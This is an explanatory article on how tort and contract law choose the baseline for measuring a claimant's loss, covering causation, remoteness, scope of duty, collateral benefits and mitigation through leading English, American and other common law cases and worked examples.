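# How tort and contract law fix the baseline for measuring loss

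## How a court measures a loss

Damages are money that a court orders one person to pay another for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass) or a breach of contract. Most damages are compensation, so the sum depends on how much worse off the claimant (the person suing) is because of what the defendant did. Courts in England, the United States, Australia and Canada share this approach. It is part of the common law, which English judges built up case by case and other English-speaking countries inherited.

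To say that someone is worse off, a court needs something to compare them with. It can observe where the claimant stands today. It has to imagine the other half of the comparison, a course of events in which the defendant did not commit the wrong. Lawyers call that imagined course of events the counterfactual or the baseline; a plainer name is the comparison world. Loss is then a subtraction:

loss = value of the comparison world to the claimant − value of the claimant's actual position

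The court assesses both values as of the same date, normally the date of its decision. If the result is zero or less, the claimant has suffered no loss, however badly the defendant behaved.

### The order of a claim

The subtraction comes late in a lawsuit. A claim for damages usually runs in this order:

1. Duty. The claimant shows that the defendant owed them a duty. In contract the duty comes from the defendant's promise. In tort the general law imposes it, as with a driver's duty to take care towards other road users.
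2. Breach. The claimant shows that the defendant did not do what the duty required.
3. Causation. The court applies the but-for test: would the harm have happened if the wrong had not? If it would, the claim for that harm normally fails.
4. Remoteness. The court leaves out some losses that the wrong did cause, because they were too unforeseeable or lay too far outside the duty.
5. Proof and sum. The claimant proves the size of the loss and the court puts a figure on it. The defendant may reduce the figure by showing that the claimant avoided part of the loss or could reasonably have done so, which lawyers call mitigation.

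*Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case reported in 1968, is a standard illustration of the but-for test. A hospital doctor negligently failed to examine a man who had swallowed arsenic, and the man died. His widow's claim failed because he would have died even with proper treatment.

A loss that passes the but-for test may still not be recoverable. *Symmetrical Use of Universal Damages Principles* (John Marks, 2009) gives the example of an employee who is wrongfully dismissed by a law firm, finds another job, and is struck by lightning in the car park on his first day there. He would have been somewhere else but for the dismissal. Few people would make the old employer pay his medical bills, and a court would reject the claim as too remote.

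The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and the amount of the loss. In English negligence law, it was unclear who had to prove remoteness until the UK Supreme Court decided *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd* (2024). According to *Remoteness control*, a note on the case by the law firm Macfarlanes, the defendant must prove that a loss is too remote, just as it must prove other defences that reduce the recoverable sum.

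The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities: a court finds a fact if it is more likely than not. Having found it, the court treats it as certain. Suppose that a claimant has suffered £10,000 of harm and the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the defendant's negligence caused it. The claimant gets £10,000, not £6,000. At 40 per cent they get nothing. (Courts handle some lost chances, and predictions about the future, differently.)

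This standard covers events that never took place as well as events that did. Some writers think it cannot be applied to the former, because no evidence could settle what would have happened, even with unlimited time and hindsight. Benjamin Teng replies in *Loss Counterfactuals* (2026, *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*) that courts have never had certainty about the past either. When two people dispute what they said in an unrecorded conversation, the judge cannot replay it and has to decide on the evidence. This reply seems to justify deciding what would have happened, but it does not make the two kinds of finding equally reliable. Teng accepts that evidence of what did happen will often be better than evidence of what would have happened, which can only be circumstantial.

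### The two rules

The contract rule comes from a dispute over a house in Croydon. In 1846 Harman agreed to grant Robinson a valid 21-year lease at £110 a year, considerably less than the house was worth. Robinson's solicitor asked whether Harman could grant the lease without anyone else's agreement, and Harman answered that the property was his "out and out". But his late father had left it to trustees, who were to pay Harman half the rent for life. The solicitor's bill was £15 12s 8d, according to the law report of *Robinson v. Harman* (1848), reprinted by Trans-Lex. Harman paid £25 into court and argued that he owed nothing more. Robinson won a verdict for a further £200, and the Court of Exchequer upheld it.

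The two sides were measuring from different comparison worlds. Had Robinson never dealt with Harman, he would have saved his solicitor's bill, and £25 more than covered that. Had Harman kept his word, Robinson would have held a cheap lease until 1867. Baron Parke, one of the three judges who gave opinions, picked the world in which Harman kept his word. A court must put the injured party, "so far as money can do it", in the same situation "as if the contract had been performed". Lawyers call this the expectation measure. (A sum that puts the claimant where they would be had they never made the contract is the reliance measure, which claimants also use at times.)

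Parke's baseline assumed a good lease, which Harman had no power to grant by himself. The court still held him to the value of what he had promised. At that time, the judges recognised an exception for sellers of land who honestly believed that they had good title. If the title turned out to be bad, these sellers owed only the buyer's expenses. Harman had virtually no title, so he fell outside the exception.

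The usual authority for tort is a Scottish coal case. James Livingstone owned an acre and a half near Airdrie with miners' cottages on it, and the Rawyards Coal Company leased the coal in the surrounding land. The company also dug out and sold the coal under his plot, cracking the cottages. That coal belonged to Livingstone, but both sides had honestly believed it was part of the company's lease and discovered the mistake only afterwards.

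By the time the case reached the House of Lords, nobody disputed the £200 for the cottages, only the sum for the coal. The trial judge had awarded the coal's market value less the cost of working it, which Quimbee's case brief, *Livingstone v. The Rawyards Coal Company*, puts at £515. The Scottish appeal judges instead awarded a royalty of £171 7s 6d, based on the rate per ton that the company was paying for the neighbouring coal. The House of Lords upheld the royalty in *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company* (1880). Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, reasoned that the plot was too small for Livingstone to mine at a profit, so the coal had been worth to him only what a neighbour already mining there would have paid for it in the ground. Livingstone's own expert witness had supplied that price.

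Lord Blackburn stated the general rule in *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co*. The court should find, as nearly as possible, the sum that will put the injured person "in the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong. Blackburn added that many things might qualify this rule. In particular, a trespasser who knew that the coal belonged to someone else could not expect all the allowances a court would make for an innocent one.

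Parke and Blackburn arguably stated the same rule in different words. Without the breach, the defendant would normally have performed the contract, and without the trespass, the coal would still be in the ground. American lawyers often state the rule once for both contract and tort, using the term "rightful position". Marks uses it to mean the position the claimant would have occupied but for the breach of duty, whether the duty came from the general law or from a contract.

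### Currency, comparator and measure

Arguments about loss easily go wrong because the word covers several questions. Teng separates three of them. The currency is what someone may have lost, such as money, a bicycle or the use of a leg. The comparator is what the court compares the actual position with. The measure is the method of converting the difference into money.

A court has to settle currency before the others, because it cannot compare two worlds without knowing what to look for in them. The choice of currency can also end a claim. In *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board*, a House of Lords case that Teng cites, the judges refused to count the cost of bringing up a healthy child as a loss that damages could cover. Measure is different in kind, because on Teng's account a person has suffered a loss once the thing in question is worse than it would have been. Pricing the loss is a practical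 step that follows because courts award compensation in money. Mental distress is still a loss even though there may be no good way to price it.

Robinson and Harman disagreed about whether the comparator was a world with the lease or a world with no agreement at all. Livingstone and the coal company agreed that without the trespass the coal would have stayed where it was, but they disagreed about how to measure its value. The court settled that by looking at what this particular owner could have done with the coal.

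Teng also distinguishes loss from damage. Damage is the harm that anyone can see straight after the event, such as the broken bicycle, and involves no comparison with an imagined world. Loss is being worse off because of the wrong. Every loss includes some damage, but damage becomes a loss only if the claimant would not have suffered it anyway. Teng renames damage "candidate-loss" so that readers don't confuse it with loss.

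This example is Teng's, with figures added. At noon, A negligently destroys B's bicycle, which is worth £200. If A had not done so, C would have destroyed it in the same way at six o'clock that day, without being at fault. The court hears the case a year later.

The loss from the same damage can be measured from two points. The position before the wrong is where B stood just before noon, regardless of what was going to happen later. B had a bicycle then and has none now, so the loss is £200. The position without the wrong is where B would be at the date of the hearing if A had taken care. B would have had no bicycle after six o'clock anyway, so B has lost only the use of it that afternoon.

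In most lawsuits, the claimant's position before the wrong is the same as the position they would have been in without it, because nothing else was about to change that position. Even careful writers therefore switch between the two. Marks quotes a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law, that tort law tries to return an injured person to something like their position "prior to the tort". Parke and Blackburn instead based their rules on performance that never came and on where the claimant "would have been".

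It may seem unfair that A pays nothing for the bicycle, since A was careless and escapes only because of C, whom A may never have met. Teng grants that this is luck, but answers that an award of £200 would move the luck to B, who would end up richer than if A had been careful. Causation is a second reason to award nothing. To find out what difference A's carelessness made, a court has to change only that and leave everything else as it was, including C. If the court removes C as well, it is measuring the effect of something other than A's wrong.

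The philosopher Stephen Perry has suggested using one baseline to decide whether the claimant was injured and another to calculate damages. The first is the claimant's position before the wrong, and the second is the position they would have been in without it. B could then truthfully say that A had injured them, but would still receive little or no compensation.

The bicycle example is simpler than real property cases. English courts have sometimes said that the loss from damage to goods is fixed at the moment of damage, and the owner of a real bicycle might well recover the £200. Teng treats such cases as possible exceptions to a general rule that the baseline is the position the claimant would have been in without the wrong, and holds that each exception needs its own justification. Judges have disagreed since the 1930s about which earlier and later events should count. A separate dispute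 concerns what courts may assume the wrongdoer would have done instead.

### One watch, two sums

The choice of comparison world can also change the award even when the parties agree on the facts. A buyer pays £100 for a watch that the seller says is a genuine antique worth £500. It is a fake worth £50. The buyer finds out, keeps the watch and sues. Assume the seller's statement was both a term of the contract and a misrepresentation that amounts to a tort, and that the buyer would not have bought the watch if told the truth.

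| | Claim in contract | Claim in tort |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong | Supplying a watch that is not as promised | Making the false statement |
| Without the wrong | The buyer pays £100 and has a watch worth £500 | The buyer keeps the £100 and has no watch |
| Gain or loss in the comparison world | £400 gain | None |
| Gain or loss in fact | £50 loss (paid £100, has a watch worth £50) | £50 loss |
| Damages | £450 | £50 |

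In contract, the buyer would have paid £100 whether or not the promise was kept, so the loss is the value promised less the value received, £500 − £50 = £450. The American Uniform Commercial Code uses the same subtraction for goods that are not as warranted. In tort, the buyer would not have bought the watch without the false statement, so the loss is the price less the value received, £100 − £50 = £50. A buyer who hands the watch back can claim the whole £100.

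A buyer can sometimes recover more in tort than in contract. If the buyer had paid £750 for the same watch, the contract sum would still be £450, because performance would have given them a watch worth £500, £250 less than they paid. In tort they would get £700 and keep the fake.

The tort figures depend on the assumption that the buyer would otherwise not have bought a watch. A court has to make this finding about the comparison world on the balance of probabilities, like any other finding. If the evidence showed that the buyer would have spent the £100 on a different watch worth £150, the comparison world would be £50 better and the loss would be £100.

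Marks gives a similar example of a worthless fake Rolex, bought for $5,000 and apparently worth $10,000. The buyer gets $5,000 for fraud and $10,000 for breach of contract. Marks took the pattern from *Smith v Bolles* (1889), which concerned a man defrauded into buying worthless shares. The US Supreme Court let him recover only what he had lost by relying on the fraud, such as the $1.50 a share he had paid, and not the $10 a share they would have been worth if the seller's account had been true. Many American authorities have since moved away from that result and let fraud victims claim the contract sum. The usual explanation is that under the older rule a deliberate liar often paid less than an honest seller who had broken a warranty by mistake.

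## Foreseeability and remoteness since 1854

Suppose the buyer of the fake watch had promised it to a collector as part of a £20,000 deal, and the collector pulled out on seeing the fake. The deal would have gone through with a genuine watch, so the lost deal passes the but-for test in contract. But the seller will probably not have to pay for it unless they knew about the deal when they sold the watch.

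English courts treat remoteness and the scope of the defendant's duty as separate limits on but-for loss. American courts apply similar limits under the name of proximate cause.

### Contract: what the carrier knew

In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial after a jury made the carriers Pickford & Co pay for a mill's lost profits. The crankshaft of the steam mill in Gloucester had broken, stopping the mill, and engineers in Greenwich needed the old shaft as a pattern for a new one. The millers paid Pickford £2 4s to take it there, and a clerk said it would arrive the next day. Pickford's neglect delayed the delivery, so the mill stood idle for several days longer than necessary.

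Baron Alderson's judgment allows a claimant to recover two kinds of loss, which lawyers call the two limbs of *Hadley*:

1. Loss that arises naturally from the breach, in the usual course of things.
2. Loss that both parties may reasonably be supposed to have had in mind, when they made the contract, as the probable result of a breach.

The second limb covers unusual losses if the claimant told the defendant about the unusual circumstances. Alderson thought that most millers who send off a broken shaft would not lose profits through a delay, because they might have a spare or the rest of the machinery might be out of order too. Oddly, he treated the carriers as knowing only that the article was a broken mill shaft and that its senders were millers, although according to the law report the millers' servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go at once. Florian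 Faust, in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, credits the case with formally bringing foreseeability into the common law of contract, but he subtitles the paper "an Understandable Miscarriage of Justice".

Alderson justified the rule by saying that if the carriers had known of the special circumstances, the two sides could have agreed special terms about damages, and that it would be unjust to take that chance away. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner turned this into an economic argument in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They call *Hadley* a penalty default, a term that the law reads into a silent contract and that the better-informed party will dislike enough to speak up.

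Suppose a carrier has 100 customers. Late delivery would cost 90 of them £10 each and the other ten £300 each, and one parcel in ten arrives late. If the carrier had to cover every loss in full and could not tell the customers apart, its expected bill would be £3.90 a parcel, which it would add to everyone's price. The ten customers with £300 at stake would get £30 worth of cover for £3.90, so they would not disclose their higher stakes. Under *Hadley*, the carrier charges £1 for the ordinary risk. Anyone with £300 at stake must either say so and pay £30 or accept £10 if the parcel is late. The carrier also learns from these disclosures which parcels need extra care.

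Jason Johnston replied in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990) that customers may stay silent even under *Hadley*, because a carrier with few competitors that hears how much is at stake can charge far more than £30. This objection depends on market power, so it seems weaker where several carriers sell extra cover at posted prices. Disclosure also takes time and trouble. If 90 of the 100 customers had £300 at stake, nearly everyone would have to speak under *Hadley*, and the opposite rule would probably take less effort overall.

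### How likely the loss has to be

Alderson referred to the "probable" result of a breach but did not say how probable it had to be. In *The Heron II* (1969), a shipowner made detours and delivered a cargo of sugar to Basrah nine days late, after the price had fallen. The shipowner did not know that the merchant meant to sell at once, but did know that Basrah had a sugar market and that prices move. The House of Lords held the shipowner liable for the fall in price. Lord Reid asked whether the loss was "not unlikely" to result from the breach, meaning that its likelihood could be well short of an even chance but the loss could not be very unusual.

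Reid thought that a tort claimant should have an easier test and recover even for quite improbable loss, unless a reasonable person would have felt free to ignore the risk. He reasoned, much as Alderson had, that someone making a contract can point out a special risk beforehand, whereas a pedestrian has no chance to negotiate with the driver about to hit them.

In *Transfield Shipping Inc. v Mercator Shipping Inc. (The Achilleas)* (2008), a House of Lords case, the loss was foreseeable in that sense, but Mercator, the shipowner, still did not recover most of it. Transfield had hired a bulk carrier from Mercator at $16,750 a day and was due to return it by 2 May 2004. Market rates had more than doubled, and Mercator agreed to hire the ship to Cargill next at $39,500 a day. Cargill could cancel if it did not have the ship by 8 May. Transfield did not return the ship until 11 May. Rates had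 fallen again, and Cargill agreed to wait only if Mercator cut the rate to $31,500 a day.

Mercator claimed the missing $8,000 a day for the whole of the Cargill hire, which came to $1,364,584.37. Transfield said it owed only the difference between the market rate and the contract rate for the nine late days, or $158,301.17. All five judges chose the smaller sum.

The judges gave different reasons for their decision. John Halladay (2009), in *Remoteness of Contractual Damages*, sorts the opinions into a narrow and a broad approach. Lord Rodger and Baroness Hale applied *Hadley* in the ordinary way and found that, when the parties extended the hire in September 2003, they would not have contemplated a loss that only an extremely volatile market could produce. Lord Hoffmann and Lord Hope asked instead whether the charterer had accepted responsibility for this kind of loss. Hoffmann relied on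 the understanding in the shipping market, since even the arbitrators who had found for Mercator accepted that lawyers would have told a charterer to expect to pay the smaller sum. He added that anyone who takes on a large and unpredictable risk will want a higher price for it, so the owner would be getting protection it had not paid for. Lord Walker adopted both sets of reasons.

Halladay finds a problem with each approach. Courts normally require the parties to foresee the type of loss but not its size. The loss of a following hire was foreseeable, and a jump in rates does not obviously make it a different type of loss. On the broad approach, it is unclear which party must prove whether the defendant accepted responsibility. English judges have since mostly kept to the ordinary test and saved Hoffmann's for unusual cases. The Singapore Court of Appeal refused to adopt Hoffmann's test in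 *MFM Restaurants v Fish & Co* (2010).

### Tort: from direct harm to foreseeable harm

For forty years English negligence law had a more generous rule. In *Re Polemis* (1921), stevedores unloading a ship at Casablanca let a plank fall into the hold. The plank struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected the spark, although some damage from a falling plank was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal held the charterers liable for the whole ship because, once the act was negligent, they had to pay for all its direct consequences, whether or not they were foreseeable.

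*Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), from New York's highest court, concerned an unforeseeable victim. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel, which contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. She lost by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo reasoned that any carelessness by the guards was towards the man with the parcel. They had breached no duty to Palsgraf, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to somebody standing at a distance. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty to avoid unreasonably dangerous acts. He accepted that the law must stop tracing consequences somewhere, but thought it did so as a matter of practical judgment.

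The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, rejected *Polemis* in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship had spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour, and the oil drifted under a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did. The Privy Council held that this minor damage could not make them liable for the fire, because a claimant had to show that the kind of damage claimed for was foreseeable.

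The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire later sued and won. Their evidence persuaded the court that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk of fire, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing. In the first case, the wharf owner could not easily argue that fire was foreseeable, because it would then have had to explain why its own men carried on welding. So the outcome under a foreseeability test can depend a good deal on what it suits the claimant to prove.

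The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) uses a different formula, the harm-within-the-risk test, under which defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is negligent because the child might have shot someone. A broken toe is a foreseeable result of giving a child something heavy, but it has nothing to do with the gun being loaded, so he is not liable for it.

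None of these tests protects a defendant from the victim's unusual frailty. Under the eggshell-skull rule, a wrongdoer takes the victim as they find them. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip, where the tissue was already premalignant. The burn set off a cancer that killed him, and his employer had to pay for the death although only a burn had been foreseeable. The frailty is there in the comparison world too. Without the splash, Smith would have been a man with a vulnerable lip and no cancer. (If the weakness would in time have harmed the victim anyway, the court awards less.)

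### Scope of duty: the valuer and the falling market

Lord Hoffmann explained the other main limit with a hypothetical case. A mountaineer worried about his knee sees a doctor, who examines it carelessly and pronounces it fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have called off, and suffers an injury that is a foreseeable result of mountaineering but unconnected with his knee. His claim passes the but-for test, but Hoffmann concluded that the doctor is not liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been fit.

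In *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), known as *SAAMCO*, valuers had carelessly overvalued property, lenders had lent against it, and the market then collapsed. The Court of Appeal began from the usual principle of putting claimants in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Lord Hoffmann, speaking for a unanimous House of Lords, called that "the wrong place to begin". He said a court must first decide what kind of loss the valuer's duty covered. The valuers had undertaken to say what the property was worth on the day they valued it and had made no promise about the market.

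Suppose a lender advances 70 on land valued at 100 but really worth 60, and would have lent nothing on a correct valuation. The cap on damages is the overvaluation, 100 − 60 = 40. The table, like a similar example in *Contributory Negligence and the SAAMCO Principle*, ignores interest and the costs of sale.

| Land fetches | Loss (70 less sale price) | Cap | Award | Left with the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
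| 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

If the land fetched 20, the Court of Appeal would have awarded the full loss of 50. It would have awarded less if the lender, properly advised, would still have made a smaller loan. If that loan had been 42, the lender would have lost 22 anyway and would recover only the other 28.

The cap did not reduce the damages of the lender after which *SAAMCO* is named. It had lent £11 million on a site in London's Docklands, where the borrowers planned to build 422 flats, according to Estates Gazette's *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd*. The site was valued at £15 million but was worth £5 million, so the cap was £10 million, slightly more than the lender's loss of about £9.75 million.

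Critics object to the cap because it assumes that the 40 of value that never existed would have survived the crash in full. In the last row of the table, the real land lost two-thirds of its value. Land truly worth 100 would presumably have fallen by the same proportion, to about 33. On that view, the overvaluation cost the lender 13, not 40. In the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), Lord Leggatt thought this criticism had force but did not change the method, because the outcome did not depend on it.

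In that case, Manchester Building Society, a mortgage lender, wanted to buy interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another) to match its mortgages. Its accountants told it in 2006 that it could use hedge accounting, which would keep swings in the swaps' value from making its accounts volatile. The society needed this because its regulator required it to hold more capital if its accounts were volatile. The advice was wrong. Interest rates fell sharply in the 2008 crash, and the society closed the swaps at a heavy loss in 2013, after the mistake had come to light.

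The lower courts refused damages for that loss, but the Supreme Court allowed them. The accountants had known that the society was asking in order to find out whether it had the capital that the rules required to hold the swaps. The society lost money because it did not. The accountants would not have been liable for losses caused by the insolvency of another party to a swap. City AM's *Supreme Court rules Grant Thornton owes Manchester Building Society £13.4m* reports the award, which the court had halved because of the society's own fault.

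Hoffmann had distinguished advisers who supply information from those who advise on a whole course of action, and had applied the cap only to the former. The Supreme Court judges now prefer to ask what risk the duty was meant to guard against. Two earlier cases show how much the answer can affect what a claimant recovers. In *Aneco* (2001), reinsurance brokers had in effect undertaken to advise on whether their client should take on a block of business, and owed the whole $35 million loss rather than the $11 million of missing cover. In the UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017), a businessman lent £200,000 relying on a loan document that wrongly said the money would go into developing a disused heating tower. His solicitors' job was to draw up the document, not to judge the investment. He recovered nothing because spending £200,000 on the tower would not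 have raised its value.

The court decided *Khan v Meadows* (2021) on the same day as *Manchester Building Society*. Ms Meadows asked her doctors' practice whether she carried the gene for haemophilia. She had the wrong test, and Dr Khan negligently led her to believe that she did not carry it. Her son was born with haemophilia and also with autism, which was unrelated. If she had known she was a carrier, she would have had the foetus tested for haemophilia and ended the pregnancy. According to the *Khan v Meadows* page on the case-law site swarb.co.uk, the trial judge awarded £9 million for both conditions. The Supreme Court allowed only the costs of haemophilia, an agreed £1.4 million. Dr Khan's duty had concerned only the haemophilia gene, and *The scope of a doctor's duty of care* (2021), by the law firm Browne Jacobson, points out that the boy would still have had autism if Dr Khan's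 advice had been right.

A more recent attempt to extend these limits failed in *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025). A developer discovered that its engineers had apparently designed several blocks of flats negligently. It paid for repairs, although it had already sold the flats and nobody had sued it. The engineers argued that the loss was outside their duty or too remote because the developer had chosen to spend the money. The Supreme Court, ruling on assumed facts before any trial, held that no rule excludes a loss on that ground. How free the developer's choice was could still affect causation and mitigation.

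### Do these rules move the baseline?

In the last row of the table, one comparison is with the position without the wrong, where the valuer reports 60 and the lender makes no loan and still has 70. The cap adds a comparison with a position where the land really is worth 100. In that case the lender makes the loan, the market falls and the lender gets back 60, on the House of Lords' assumption that the extra value survives. The valuer could not have brought this about by taking more care, since a careful valuation does not make land more valuable. But an award of 40, added to the 20 from the sale, leaves the lender with the same 60.

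*Khan v Meadows* fits the same pattern. The award matches the loss measured against a world in which the advice was true and the child had autism but not haemophilia. The scope-of-duty rule could therefore be restated as a rule about baselines, under which the court would compare the claimant's actual position with either the position without the wrong or the position if the advice had been true, whichever is worse.

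The judges in *Manchester Building Society* resisted this. The majority treated the second world only as a cross-check, because the parties had begun to argue over elaborate imaginary worlds and had led the Court of Appeal into error. Lord Leggatt gave an example where the question hardly makes sense. A solicitor fails to tell a lender that the borrower was once bankrupt, and the borrower defaults. It isn't useful to ask whether this borrower would have repaid if he had never been bankrupt, but the default is plainly the risk the solicitor should have warned about.

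The remoteness cases are harder to restate in this way. In *Hadley*, the comparison world was one in which the shaft arrived on time and the mill earned its profits. The court kept that comparison world but held that the jury should leave the profits out.

In *The Actual Loss Illusion* (2024), Andrew Fell and Iain Field object to calling such rules limits. They argue that there are so many of them that suffering a loss because of a wrong is never in itself a sufficient reason for compensation, and that the exceptions explain the results better than the principle does. They may be right about why claimants win or lose, but a court still needs the but-for comparison to know what it is limiting. In valuers' cases, it calculates the but-for loss before considering the duty.

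The order of those steps can change the award. In *Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways* (2000), a lender lost £611,748 after a £500,000 overvaluation and was itself 20 per cent to blame. A lower court took the 20 per cent off the £500,000 cap and awarded £400,000, which would have been correct if the cap had defined the loss. Estates Gazette reports that the House of Lords instead took the 20 per cent off the whole £611,748. That left £489,398, which was below the cap, so the lender received all of it.

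## Benefits that follow a wrong since the 1850s

A wrong sometimes benefits the claimant as well as harming them, as when an insurer pays out, strangers raise a fund, or the claimant replaces a faulty machine with a better one. The subtraction that defines loss should count any gain the claimant would not have had without the wrong. English courts start from this principle. In the House of Lords case *Longden v. British Coal Corporation* (1997), Lord Hope repeated that a claimant can normally recover only the net loss, after deducting whatever they gained from the accident. But by then judges had been making exceptions for well over a century.

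### Insurance, gifts and pensions

In September 1850, the crew of the steamer Monticello mistook the light of the schooner Northwestern for a lighthouse, and the steamer hit and sank the schooner on Lake Huron. The schooner's owner won $6,150. The steamer's master objected that insurers had already paid the owner, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *The Propeller Monticello v. Mollison* (1854). It compared the insurance to a wager between other people, "with which the trespasser has no concern". The insurers could ask the admiralty court for their share of the damages.

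English judges reached the same result in *Bradburn v Great Western Railway* (1874). A passenger hurt by the railway's negligence recovered full damages although his accident insurer had paid him. Later courts treated gifts the same way, as in *Redpath v Belfast and County Down Railway* (1947), where the money came from a public fund for the victims of a railway accident. American lawyers call this the collateral source rule, under which compensation from a source independent of the wrongdoer does not reduce the damages.

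The usual argument for ignoring insurance, that the victim paid the premiums, is rather weak on its own, because without the wrong the victim would have paid the same premiums and received nothing for them. Other arguments are based on what would happen if courts deducted insurance payouts and gifts from damages. People would have less reason to insure themselves. Donors who meant to help an injured passenger would end up helping the railway company. A careless driver would pay less for hitting someone with good insurance than for hitting someone with none.

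The main objection to ignoring insurance payouts and gifts when setting damages is that the victim gets paid twice. Suppose a driver negligently does £1,000 of damage to a car and the owner's insurer pays for the repair. If the driver must still pay £1,000, the owner seems to gain £1,000. Often, though, the insurer can reclaim its money from the damages, a right called subrogation. The driver then bears the cost, and the owner and the insurer end up where they would have been without the accident. The objection is stronger for gifts, and for accident policies that pay an agreed sum and give the insurer no right to reclaim it.

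In *Parry v Cleaver* (1969), the House of Lords had to decide whether a pension was like insurance. A car had hit a policeman on traffic duty, and he left the force with a disability pension to which he had contributed. The judges did not deduct this pension from his lost wages up to the age at which he would have retired from the police. After that age, he claimed the larger retirement pension he would have had, and they deducted the disability pension from it. Unlike the disability pension, sick pay reduces damages for lost wages.

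British Coal tried to avoid this in *Longden*. A load of steel had crushed a 36-year-old colliery worker's foot, and he retired with a lump sum of £10,185.91 and a pension that had reached £5,199 a year by the trial. Had he worked until 60, he would have received a lump sum of £33,242 and a pension of £11,080 a year. British Coal set everything the scheme would pay him before 60 against what he would lose afterwards, and concluded that he had lost no pension. The judges refused to set the pension payments from before 60 against the later loss, and deducted only the part of the lump sum attributable to the years after 60, about £1,630.

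### Medical bills that nobody paid

American hospitals often accept much less from insurers than they bill. A driver for Hamilton Meats negligently injured Rebecca Howell, and the jury awarded her $189,978.63 for past treatment, the full amount of her medical bills. The trial judge reduced this to $59,691.73 by subtracting the $130,286.90 that the hospital and the surgeon's practice had written off under agreements with her insurer. For example, the hospital billed $122,841 for her surgery, of which the insurer paid $24,380 and Howell paid $3,566.

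She argued that the discount was a benefit of the insurance she had bought, so the collateral source rule protected it. An appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court of California restored the reduction in *Howell v. Hamilton Meats* (2011), by six votes to one according to Ford (2011). The majority accepted that Howell could recover what her insurer had paid. But it reasoned that the written-off amount was not a loss to her, because neither she nor the insurer ever had to pay it. The collateral source rule therefore did not apply to that amount.

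That reasoning has an awkward exception. The court relied on a passage in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* under which someone who gets a service cheaply can claim only what they paid, unless the provider meant the low price as a gift. A patient can therefore apparently claim the full price if the surgeon cut the bill out of kindness, but not if an insurer negotiated the same cut. The patient doesn't owe the difference in either case, so the absence of a debt can't be the whole explanation.

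*Howell* left the collateral source rule in place, but California's legislature had already cut it back for two groups of defendants. Health professionals sued for negligence can tell the jury about the patient's insurance payments. Public bodies can ask the judge after trial to deduct some payments, up to half of what the claimant would otherwise receive. Simms and Danko (2011), in *Supreme Court puts plaintiffs through the Hamilton Meats grinder*, written for claimants' lawyers, noted that the court itself acknowledged taking a minority view. On the defence side, a law firm's forecast in *Howell v. Hamilton Meat & Provisions, Inc* (Barnes and Tuohy, 2011) was that awards for past medical expenses might fall by as much as 25 to 50 per cent, while Howell's own award fell by 69 per cent.

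### Mitigation: new turbines and an old cruise ship

A wrongfully dismissed employee has to mitigate their loss by looking for other work. A claimant who avoids a loss cannot recover it, even if they did more to avoid it than a court would have expected.

The leading case on avoided loss is *British Westinghouse v Underground Electric Railways* (1912). Westinghouse had supplied the railway company with steam turbines that gave too little power and used too much coal. The company ran them for some years, then replaced them with a newer design and claimed the price of the replacements. The new turbines were so economical that buying them would have paid off even if the old ones had met the contract. The House of Lords held that the company had to give credit for the savings, which exceeded the price. It could still claim for the coal it had wasted before the change.

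The claim for the price of the new turbines would also have failed on a strict comparison. If the company would have bought them anyway, the breach did not cause the expense. Otherwise, the breach led to a purchase that more than paid for itself.

Under Lord Haldane's test in *British Westinghouse*, a profitable step taken after a breach reduces damages only if it arose out of the consequences of the breach. Fell and Field contrast *Jamal v Moolla Dawood* (1916), where a buyer refused to go through with a purchase of shares. The seller later sold them for more than the contract price, but still recovered the difference between the contract price and the market price on the day of the breach, because he held the shares at his own risk once the buyer had backed out.

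The UK Supreme Court considered the same issue, with much larger sums, in *Globalia Business Travel S.A.U. v Fulton Shipping Inc of Panama* (2017), known as *The New Flamenco* after the cruise ship involved. The charterers agreed orally in June 2007 to extend their hire of the ship until November 2009. They then denied having agreed and returned the ship in October 2007. The owners sold it at about that time for $23,765,000. By November 2009 it was worth $7,000,000.

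According to Steamship Mutual's *The "New Flamenco"*, the owners claimed €7,558,375 in lost profits. The charterers answered that selling the ship early had saved the owners $16,765,000, or €11,251,677. On those figures, the breach had left the owners about €3.7 million better off. The arbitrator and the Court of Appeal gave the charterers credit for the saving, so the owners would have received nothing. The High Court and the Supreme Court refused it.

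Lord Clarke, giving the Supreme Court's reasons, said that the breach had cost the owners two years of income from hiring out the ship. If they had hired her out to others, those earnings would have reduced their claim. Selling her could not replace the hire income. The owners could have sold her at any time, even during the charter, and chose when to do it at their own risk. If ship prices had risen after the sale, they could not have claimed the missed increase from the charterers.

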